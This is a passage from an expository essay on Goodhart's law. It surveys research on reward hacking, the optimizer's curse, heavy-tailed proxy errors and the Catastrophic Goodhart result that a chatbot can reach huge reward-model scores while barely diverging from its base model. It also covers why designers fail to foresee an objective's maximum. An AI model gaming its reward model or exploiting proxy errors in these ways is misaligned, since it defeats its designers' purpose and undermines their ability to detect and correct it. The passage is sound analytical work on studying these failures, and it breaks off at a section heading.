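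With beauty at zero, no feasible state in the example is worth more than 4.25. A world at (3, 3) is worth 6, so Actual Balance holds and there is a loss. A world at (2, 2) is worth 4, so Actual Balance fails and there is a gain. The condition gives the right answer in both cases, which compactness did not.

The argument reaches its conclusion partly by assuming most of it. The theorem about floors guarantees that the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than today. Still, the argument turns a vague worry into a question that people can try to answer about a particular proxy. Neth's example is a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for more. But if every paper had the lowest possible significance, no number of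 them would make up for it.

He thinks Actual Balance is often plausible, because the world is already fairly well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is least convincing where things are going badly. If a proxy for relieving a famine counted calories and ignored flavour, maximising it might produce very dull food but still greatly improve the situation.

How the parts of V combine also matters, as it did for the fragility of value. If V were happiness *times* beauty, any state without beauty would have no value, and Actual Balance would hold from (2, 2) as well as from (3, 3). If V is an average of many parts and the proxy omits only one, Actual Balance will probably fail.

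Both conditions depend only on how V ranks the states, so neither measures how large a loss is. With Neth's S-shaped function, going from (3, 3) to the proxy's optimum reduces V only from 0.998 to 0.986. Even in the original example, the proxy's optimum has nearly two-thirds of the highest possible V. This is a failure, but a much less severe one than the galaxy of molecular smileys. The model produces an outcome that bad only if losing an omitted feature destroys nearly all the value of everything else, or if the feature itself can become extremely bad.

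The theorem also describes where the robot eventually ends up by optimising, but not how long it takes to get there, as Neth acknowledges. He also notes that other causes may stop the omitted features from reaching their floors, since no optimiser controls everything, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

### Leaving something out and weighting it wrongly

A proxy can go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose the designer measures beauty but gives it too little weight, so the proxy is 9x + y instead of x + y. The robot's best state is then about (4.17, 1), where V is 5.17. With the less extreme proxy 4x + y, it is (4, 2), where V is 6. The robot gives up beauty completely only when happiness counts at least 19 times as much as beauty.

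Including beauty in the proxy helps much more when beauty's floor is low. With a floor of −100, the proxy that ignores beauty leads to a V of −95.7, as before. The proxy 9x + y still stops at (4.17, 1), because below that point giving up a unit of beauty yields too little happiness to be worthwhile, even with happiness weighted nine times as heavily. A designer who suspects that something matters may therefore do much better to include it with a roughly guessed weight than to leave it out. This depends on each further unit of beauty yielding less happiness than the last. If the robot could always exchange beauty for happiness one for one, any proxy that gave happiness even slightly more weight would drive beauty to its floor.

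*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that make the wrong trade-offs between features when the range of feasible states is bounded. It proves that maximising such a proxy can lower V to a given catastrophic level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is that bad. In the happiness example with floors at zero, the lowest V at any Pareto optimum is 4.25, so maximising such a proxy cannot lower V below that. The worst feasible state is (0, 0), but a robot maximising a proxy that rewards both features would not choose it, because it could have more of both.

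All these proxies have a stable relationship with the features they measure. Neth's proof also covers a proxy that measures something people don't value but that has usually been correlated with what they do value. If V is x and the proxy is y, then x is an omitted feature, and maximising y pushes x to its minimum. This is one explanation for why a correlation can disappear under optimisation pressure. The model doesn't include random error in the proxy, which is a separate problem.

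### When two objectives can never come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. They call U and V *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

The proxy and the true value rank these two policies in opposite orders. If no pair of policies is ranked this way, U and V are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy can never reduce the true value.

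In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the two rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The proxy sometimes gives equal scores to options the owner ranks differently, but it never scores the worse option higher. Leaving out the kitchen is safe here partly because the rooms don't compete for resources, so the robot has no reason to make the kitchen dirtier in order to clean the attic.

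Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy counts them equally. Any two clean rooms are then worth more than any one, which matches the proxy's ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner would rather have a clean kitchen than a clean attic and bedroom, and the proxy still scores the two rooms higher.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. When the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that tosses a coin each day and cleans the attic only if it lands heads scores an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true value. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true value. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the owner is better off with the second.

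Skalse and colleagues prove that this is bound to happen. If the option set contains every policy, including random ones, then U and V are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because policies can be mixed. Cleaning the whole house scores 3 on the true value and 2 on the proxy, and doing nothing scores 0 on both, so the robot can get any score in between by cleaning the whole house on some fraction of days, chosen at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 1 on the true value, the same as cleaning the whole house on a third of days, but 0 on the proxy, the same as doing nothing. Cleaning the whole house on any fraction of days between zero and a third therefore scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen, but lower on the true value. Ruling this out requires U and V to give the same equivalent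 fraction for every policy, in which case they rank all policies in the same order.

The result doesn't depend on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions about limited resources or worsening trades. It also holds if the robot can choose only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the robot has a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not trivial and does not rank the policies exactly as V does.

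Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable if some policy has a low U and a high V, even if an optimiser is unlikely to find it. They give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The maximum of a hackable proxy also need not be bad. If the proxy ignores the kitchen, a robot gets the highest score by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which gives the owner at least two of the three possible points. The theorem shows that a perfect guarantee is almost never available, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect without one.

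*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true value under some reference policy, and counts one as hackable only if maximising it gives a lower V than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to leave things as they are, hacking in this sense is very close to the loss that Actual Balance predicts. The definition would then count maximising happiness as hacking from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

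### A dilemma for decision theory

Skalse and colleagues conclude that even for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, it is risky to give a robot a simple objective that leaves out the other things people value. The simple objective is a proxy for those broader values and, by the theorem, the two are hackable. The designer has to either encode the broader values, which may be impossible, or accept the risk.

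Neth argues that anyone who applies decision theory has the same problem. The theory recommends maximising a utility function but doesn't supply one. A function that covers everything people care about is too complicated to write down, and maximising a narrower one, such as money, eventually does harm if Actual Balance holds. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run. Among these he includes cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

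A decision theorist might reply that people should keep their preferences consistent and don't need to write the function down. Theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, that person behaves *as if* they were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that somebody who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Neth answers that consistency is too weak a requirement to give much guidance. An AI could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone. Asking it to learn people's preferences as well doesn't avoid the problem, since under the usual assumptions that amounts to learning their utility functions.

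Neth's argument has less force against cost-benefit analysis as governments practise it. A ministry might compare a few road schemes rather than search every feasible state of the world, and people can object if a scheme would destroy something the analysis leaves out. Neth accepts that proxies often improve things in the short run, and that changing the proxy or stopping in time may help, although both have problems. He expects the danger to be greater with AI systems, because their training often involves a lot of optimisation pressure and a single system may operate worldwide.

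## The view that harm depends on the size and shape of the errors

A proxy can take everything relevant into account and still be inaccurate, as when a thorough surveyor gets the price of a house wrong by ten per cent. Theorists study such errors with the formula from the hiring example, U = V + X, where X is now any error in the proxy. They ask what happens to V when somebody selects options with a high U. The answers range from almost no harm to unlimited harm, depending on how large the errors are, how often extreme errors occur, and whether bad options have different errors from good ones.

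### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst expects that much on average and gets zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations.

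This assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The estimate for the best option is then correct on average, and the highest estimate is at least as high as that one. The option with the highest estimate is the one chosen, and it is worth no more than the best option. So on average the highest estimate is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

A disappointed analyst may still have made the right choice. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects an error in their original simulation of three options whose true values differ. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the average disappointment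 is 0.07.

Errors can do much more damage when they are larger for some options than for others. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an agent has unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate for a good action is usually about 12. The highest for a bad action averages about 96, because one of the five is likely to have a large upward error. A bad action has the highest estimate overall about 90 per cent of the time, so the agent's choice is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 if it chose at random.

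### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates before comparing them. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind usually are, and states how accurate each estimate is. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, the correction keeps only a fraction of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. As in the hiring example, this fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. The less accurate an estimate is, the closer the correction moves it to the prior mean.

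In Yudkowsky's example, the ten true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. If the agent uses a prior with the same mean and standard deviation, an estimate of 12 for a good action hardly changes, because the fraction is 0.98. An estimate of 96 for a bad action drops to about −3, because the fraction is 0.02. A bad action would now need an estimate above 700 to be chosen, so the agent almost always chooses a good one.

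All of this improvement comes from knowing which estimates are unreliable. If the agent assumed that all ten errors had the same spread, the correction would shrink every estimate in the same proportion. The agent would be less disappointed but would choose the same bad action.

The correction can tolerate some mistakes. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) developed a version that adjusts separately for each experiment, so that the result depends less on the choice of prior. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in use at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company picking its most successful experiments compares far fewer options than a powerful AI might.

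### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's curse*. Suppose an AI maximises a proxy U that is an unbiased estimate of V for every option. It will still tend to choose options where U exceeds V, because an upward error raises an option's score. The AI need not be hostile to its designers for this to happen.

An analyst who suffers from the optimizer's curse eventually sees the results and can learn to be more sceptical. An AI whose goal is U has no such reason for scepticism, because it gets the U it was looking for and the outcome disappoints only its designers.

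Yudkowsky expects the curse to get worse as an AI searches more options. He also warns that a Bayesian correction may not help, because a wide search will find options for which the prior or the assumed accuracy of the estimates is wrong. Suppose there are a million options, with true values distributed as in the prior above, and the agent believes that all its errors have a standard deviation of 2. For 1,000 of the options, the standard deviation is really 100. Among the accurately estimated options, the one with the highest estimate is worth about 67. The agent will instead choose one of the 1,000, with a corrected estimate of around 317 and a true value of around 2. It loses nearly all the benefit of the search because it misjudged the accuracy of one estimate in a thousand.

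He grants that nobody had convincingly worked out exactly when the curse occurs, and he notes a case in which picking the highest score is still the best strategy.

### When hard selection is harmless

In that case, V and X are both normally distributed. If they are also independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected true value is half the score, as in the hiring example. An option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average and one that scores 12 is worth 6, so selecting for higher scores always increases the expected true value.

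If an option's value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a score of 6 is e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6. One very extreme draw is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones, so options with very high scores tend to be both good and lucky.

If an agent searches a billion such options, the top score will be about 8.6, and the option it picks will be worth about 4.3. The best option is worth about 6.1, so the agent gets around 70 per cent of what it could have got with a perfect measure, which is a moderate loss.

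The proxy can still be an excellent target even though it ceases to be a good measure, in Strathern's words, among high-scoring options. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all options but about 0.2 among those that score above 6, because their scores are similar and differ mostly by luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

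### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part containing its extreme values. Under a normal distribution the tail is light. Fewer than 1 per cent of the values that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x³. Then 51 per cent of errors above 4 are also above 5. Formally, a distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

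e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, they are probably both very tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of two billion dollars, probably one is a billionaire and the other has ordinary wealth.

The same thing happens to U when the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so it gives almost no information about V. The table compares two kinds of error when V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but has a tail proportional to 1/x³.

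| Score (U) | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

The heavy-tailed proxy works fairly well up to a score of 3, but beyond about 4, higher scores mean lower expected value. A designer who had only seen scores up to 3 would have no reason to stop pursuing higher ones.

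Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out the general case in 2023, and it appears as a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that X has a slightly stronger version of a heavy tail, and that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor proportional to x. Under these assumptions, as the threshold for U rises, the expected V of the options above it returns to the average for all options. If V has the heavier tail instead, extreme scores are nearly all true value. This could be the case for an investor choosing between start-ups, since a few companies become thousands of times more valuable than the rest.

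"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the average. It echoes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a machine learning model completely loses one skill while learning another. As long as the errors are independent of the true value, selecting for a high U never does worse on average than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's original post, gives a short proof. Among the options with a particular error x, requiring U to be at least t means requiring V to be at least t − x, which removes the options with the lowest V and so cannot lower the average. This is true for every x, so it is true overall.

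How bad the average is depends on what the options are. If they are chatbot answers, an average one is merely no better than before, but if they are arrangements of all the matter on Earth, an average one contains no living people.

### How selective one can safely be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how far selection can go before it becomes counterproductive. If the error has a power-law tail like the one above and V has an upper limit, trouble can begin when the fraction of options selected falls to roughly

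√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between U and V over all options. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping no fewer than about half the options. With 0.99, it means keeping the top 14 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is far better than most real measures achieve.

These alarming figures depend on the assumptions. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave V a power-law tail as well, though lighter than the error's, selection kept helping for much longer. In their illustration, a designer following the formula would stop at selecting about one option in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four million. The correlation was the same in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to decide when to stop, because it mostly reflects ordinary options and the damage comes from rare ones.

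### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

Kwa and colleagues apply the idea of heavy tails to the way developers commonly train chatbots. People compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the chatbot to score highly with the reward model, but subtract a penalty for changing too much from the original, or base, model:

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ base model).

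D is the KL divergence between the two models' behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is reliable for answers like the base model's, so a chatbot that stays close to the base model will not exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the rewards for the base model's answers have a heavy tail, then for any target average reward, some new model exceeds it with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as anyone likes.

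To see how, suppose the chance that the base model's answer earns a reward above t is 1/t³. The new model copies the base model except that one time in 10,000 it gives an answer with a reward above a million. These rare answers add at least 100 to the average reward. The base model gives such an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence is roughly

10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.003 nats,

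where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If the new model instead gives an answer with a reward above a billion one time in ten million, it still adds at least 100 to the average, but the divergence falls to about 0.000005. By comparison, if the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding 100 to the average would take a divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

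A low divergence does limit the true value V if V has a light tail. So a new model that hardly differs from the base model can have an enormous average reward while being hardly more useful. These theorems don't assume that V and X are independent.

Kwa and colleagues show that such models exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which might allow V to grow too. An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, warned that it could be impossible to tell such a model from the base model by watching its behaviour. One reader replied that rewards large enough to have this effect would be easy to spot as outliers during training, and the post now says "difficult" rather than "impossible". The remaining worry is about future systems whose training is harder to inspect.

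### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has seven billion. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random text, and gave Starling another 16,000 strings written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed, and so did Starling's rewards for the chatbot's text. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random text was ambiguous.

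Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so the researchers also used an automated search for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best result had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but it was gibberish that the chatbot would almost never write. A model that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the original chatbot would exceed 13 nats. With these reward models, a chatbot therefore cannot get a high average reward from rare, extreme answers while staying close to its original behaviour.

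This is reassuring about two small reward models, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search may have missed much better ones. The test also measured the tail of U, which usually indicates how heavy the tail of X is but doesn't prove it. And rewards for conversation may be a poor guide to rewards for acting in the world, some of which, such as financial returns, are known to have heavy tails.

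If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, Kwa and colleagues' theorems imply that harder optimisation should keep improving the chatbot. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had found that true quality eventually falls when training optimises too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of V.

### Errors that depend on the true value

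The most doubtful assumption in this approach is that an option's error is independent of its true value. Molecular smileys and a research proposal written to manipulate its judge would both have large errors because of the kind of option they are, and both would have little or no true value. Treating such errors as random noise leaves out this extremal form of Goodhart's law, which is what people were worried about.

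Dependence can be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a poster at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, study errors that are correlated with V. If V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then selecting for scores above a high threshold m gives an expected true value of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

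With a = 4 and b = 1, each extra point of U brings 0.8 points of V if the covariance is zero. It brings 0.69 if the covariance is 1.5, because better options are then more overrated, and 1.25 if it is −1.5, because better options are then underrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, in which case selection always helps. Even without that assumption, the formula gives a positive result whenever U and V are positively correlated to begin with, and nobody would knowingly choose a proxy without that correlation.

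But joint normality assumes that V and U have the same straight-line relationship among extreme options as among ordinary ones, and the smileys violate this assumption. Without it, light tails no longer guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others.

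Removing the errors from the best options makes selection much less useful than it is with the same error everywhere, because the best options no longer get large errors in their favour as often as the mediocre ones. To score 10, an accurately measured option has to be worth 10, which happens less than once in 10²² options. A mediocre option needs only an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, which is millions of billions of times more common. So nearly all the top scorers are mediocre, and however hard anyone selects, the expected true value never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say it returns to zero, but it approaches 1, because the better mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.) If every option had the larger, independent error, the expected true value would rise without limit.

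Selection can also do far worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, so the proxy looks equally reliable for good and bad options by the usual checks. The error differs only in having a slightly heavier tail for worse options. At high enough thresholds this difference dominates, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Yudkowsky's ten actions are a small example of the same effect, because the bad actions have the most extreme errors.

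Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example shows that errors with lighter tails can do more harm. The true value V is never negative and averages 1, the smallest possible error is 1, and options with a lower V tend to have larger errors. Selecting for scores above m lowers the expected V to about 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the expected V is about one ten-thousandth if b is 3 and one hundred-millionth if b is 5, because with the lighter tail only an extremely bad option is likely to produce an error that large.

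These examples are artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more realistic case. An algorithm recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, and the user's stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer tests the algorithms on a model of the user in which this drift is too weak. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the test score and the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest test score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that a single wrong assumption in a test can produce the kind of error that leads a designer to select a bad version.

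### Which conclusions survive

The optimizer's curse holds without independence, since the argument for it assumes only unbiased estimates. The theorem about KL penalties also holds without independence. According to that theorem, a small divergence from the base model does not prevent an enormous and meaningless reward if rewards have a heavy tail.

Most of the reassuring results fail without independence. Light-tailed errors no longer guarantee that selection helps, and selection may do worse than chance. If the errors have a much heavier tail than V, extreme scores will still tend to come from extreme errors, but V need no longer return to the average. It will be whatever is typical of the options with the most extreme errors, which could be excellent, mediocre or terrible.

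A designer therefore needs to know what kind of option gets the largest upward errors. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know this in advance. Measuring the tail of the error would require a formula for V, and designers who had one would not need a proxy. They also identify a second source of error: training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the proxy, because the data are limited, the model cannot represent every possible behaviour, and training stops before it reaches the best solution. They conclude that harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default, that no one can tell in advance where it begins, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

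The claim about the breaking point is well supported. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples have the same correlation but very different breaking points, and the expected values in the table look harmless until the score passes 3. The claim about the default is weaker. Not knowing an error's tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and showing that errors exist doesn't show that they are large or that they favour bad options. Maier and colleagues do give a reason to expect trouble, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy ignores. But this is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted features and needs the same assumptions about the resources those features require.

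People can also learn something about V without a formula for it, by judging high-scoring options. They may also be able to predict where the largest errors are. For example, Yudkowsky thought of the encrypted stream after hearing a description of compression progress, without measuring the tail of any distribution.

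## Why people fail to foresee the maximum

Schmidhuber had worked on curiosity rewards for nearly twenty years before his 2009 talk, but Yudkowsky had thought of the encrypted stream by the question period. Yudkowsky guesses that Schmidhuber never considered it, because it was strange and appealed to him less than art and science. Schmidhuber may instead have thought of it and seen no need to mention it.

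Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* lists reasons why people might fail to foresee an objective's maximum. There may be too many options to search, people may look only among normal, good options, or they may be attached to a worthy goal and resist a counterexample when somebody else finds one. The page describes its account as psychologizing and gives no data. Its published examples are compression progress and two separate proposals to train an AI on smiling faces. There is some evidence for testing the explanations, though, because psychologists have studied how options come to mind and programmers have recorded many objectives that surprised them.

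### Too many options to check

Nobody can examine every possible arrangement of the matter on Earth, but a designer can reject an objective without finding its global maximum by finding one bad option that outscores the good ones. Wiring people's faces into permanent smiles is reason enough to reject the smile objective, even though it scores far lower than molecular smileys.

The chance of finding a problem by random checks therefore depends on the fraction of options that would reveal it. If one option in a hundred would, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem, whether there are a million options or 10⁸⁰. The learned judge's mistakes were hard to find this way because they were rare, not because there were a billion options.

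People check far fewer than 300. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to make decisions, such as what to cook, and then list everything that had come to mind. Participants typically listed two to four options.

A simulation by Morris and colleagues shows why this can be sensible. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. It knows how well each action usually turns out, but needs one unit to work out what an action is worth in the present situation, and 25 units to carry one out. An agent that evaluates all 1,000 actions has time to act only once. An agent that always follows habit can act 41 times, but never notices when the situation has changed. Unless habit was a perfect guide, the most successful agents evaluated between 2 and 12 actions, chosen from those that usually turn out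 well.

This is a good way to choose dinner, because people do it every day and a poor meal does little harm. Morris and colleagues say they are not modelling one-off decisions, such as where to go to college. Choosing an objective for a very powerful AI could be one.

A designer who has considered only three options may also underestimate how many are missing, because people don't allow enough for what has been left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found this in *Fault Trees*. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three of the branches, to which the first group had assigned 39 failures. The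 second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14.

The missing branches included the starter and the ignition, which most drivers have heard of. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who know more about the subject make a smaller error, but they still don't adjust enough. A designer may likewise know that a list of options is incomplete and still trust it too much.

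The number of options explains why people miss some of them, but not why they miss the bad ones in particular. A designer who randomly picked ways of producing smiles would pick terrible ones at least as often as pleasant ones.

### Searching among normal, good options

Arbital mainly suggests that the brain looks for plans the person would like, so somebody trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. The brain may also skip plans that break familiar patterns, such as those using molecular machinery, which solves very few everyday problems. If maxima tend to lie at extremes, as Yudkowsky argues, they will often be among the options that people skip.

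Research on ordinary decisions gives this some support. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed studies from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable.

In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent were ones they generally liked more than average and only 13 per cent were ones they liked less. Only 49 per cent were better than average for somebody who had just had surgery, and 33 per cent were worse. But people chose well from the foods they had thought of, and 85 per cent of the dinners they picked were better than average for the situation.

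Another experiment asked 387 people to name the meal they would most want or least want somebody to cook for them. People asked for the worst meal were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as people asked for the best meal were to think of one they disliked. To rule out the possibility that people just know more meals they like, Morris and colleagues repeated the test with the months of the year, after teaching people to associate each month with a number of points. People again thought of good months when looking for the worst one, but the result was significant in only one of the two batches of data, and Morris and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

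The experiments with months also show that the number of options can't be the whole explanation, since there are only twelve months and everybody knows them. In three of these experiments, people first learned how many points each month was worth, then had to choose one whose third letter came late in the alphabet. People knew the points were irrelevant to this choice, but months with more points were still slightly more likely to come to mind. The months with the very fewest points also came to mind a little more often than average ones, perhaps because something extremely bad can be memorable. This doesn't fit a simple filter against bad options.

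Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, tested whether people think of what is common, what is good or some mixture. They gave each of 100 people 20 everyday quantities from a list of 40, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, and asked for the first number that came to mind. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal for the same quantities. The typical first number lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

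In a second experiment, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called flubbing and showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some learned that flubbing was healthy and others that more than a few minutes was dangerous. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes in the healthy group and 34 in the dangerous group, although both groups saw the same times.

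The best model of these answers multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was, and it fitted much better than a model that added the two. Suppose plans work the same way, and each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 for how common it is and another for how good it is. A familiar, pleasant plan that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.81 overall. A strange, horrible plan that scores 0.01 on both gets 0.0001, so it is about 8,000 times less likely to come to mind. But plans are much more complicated than minutes on a scale, and what comes to mind probably depends on more than how typical or valued something is. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* describes seven later experiments, with over 2,000 people, that suggest other factors matter too.

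Moral judgement affects even what people call possible. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than people who had time to think. The effect was weaker for irrational acts. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that this is practical, because it keeps people from spending time on things they shouldn't do anyway. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect, but it did not change as they had predicted when the acts took place in a war, where some killing is permissible.

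A designer can spend years on an objective, so an effect that weakens when people have time to think is poor evidence about design. People can also search for outcomes they don't want when they have a reason to. Arbital points out that a chess player looks for the opponent's best moves, which are the worst ones for the player. Similarly, in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips says he thinks people have a separate way of considering what others might do, since it would be a terrible idea never to imagine anything bad happening to you.

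Arbital's explanation is that chess players deliberately think from their opponent's side, but somebody who feels warmly towards an imagined AI may not think from the AI's side. It also suggests that some goals are harder to imagine than others. People have always had enemies, so they can easily picture an AI that hates them, but none of their ancestors ever met anybody who wanted to turn everything into tiny smiles.

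No participants in these experiments were asked to design an objective or predict what would maximise one. Those in the worst-meal experiment were told to limit their answers to normal meals, which excludes the strange options that matter here.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts in reinforcement learning write rewards for an agent in a small simulated world. The agent had to eat as often as possible, but couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, although the agent maximises its total reward over time. For example, it may seem reasonable to give 1 point for each step on which the agent is fed and half a point for each step on which it is hungry but not thirsty. The agent may then earn more by standing next to the water forever than by walking to the food and back.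 Standing by the water is neither immoral nor strange, so we don't need a filter against bad options to explain why a designer who scores each situation separately would miss this plan.

### Attachment to a worthy goal

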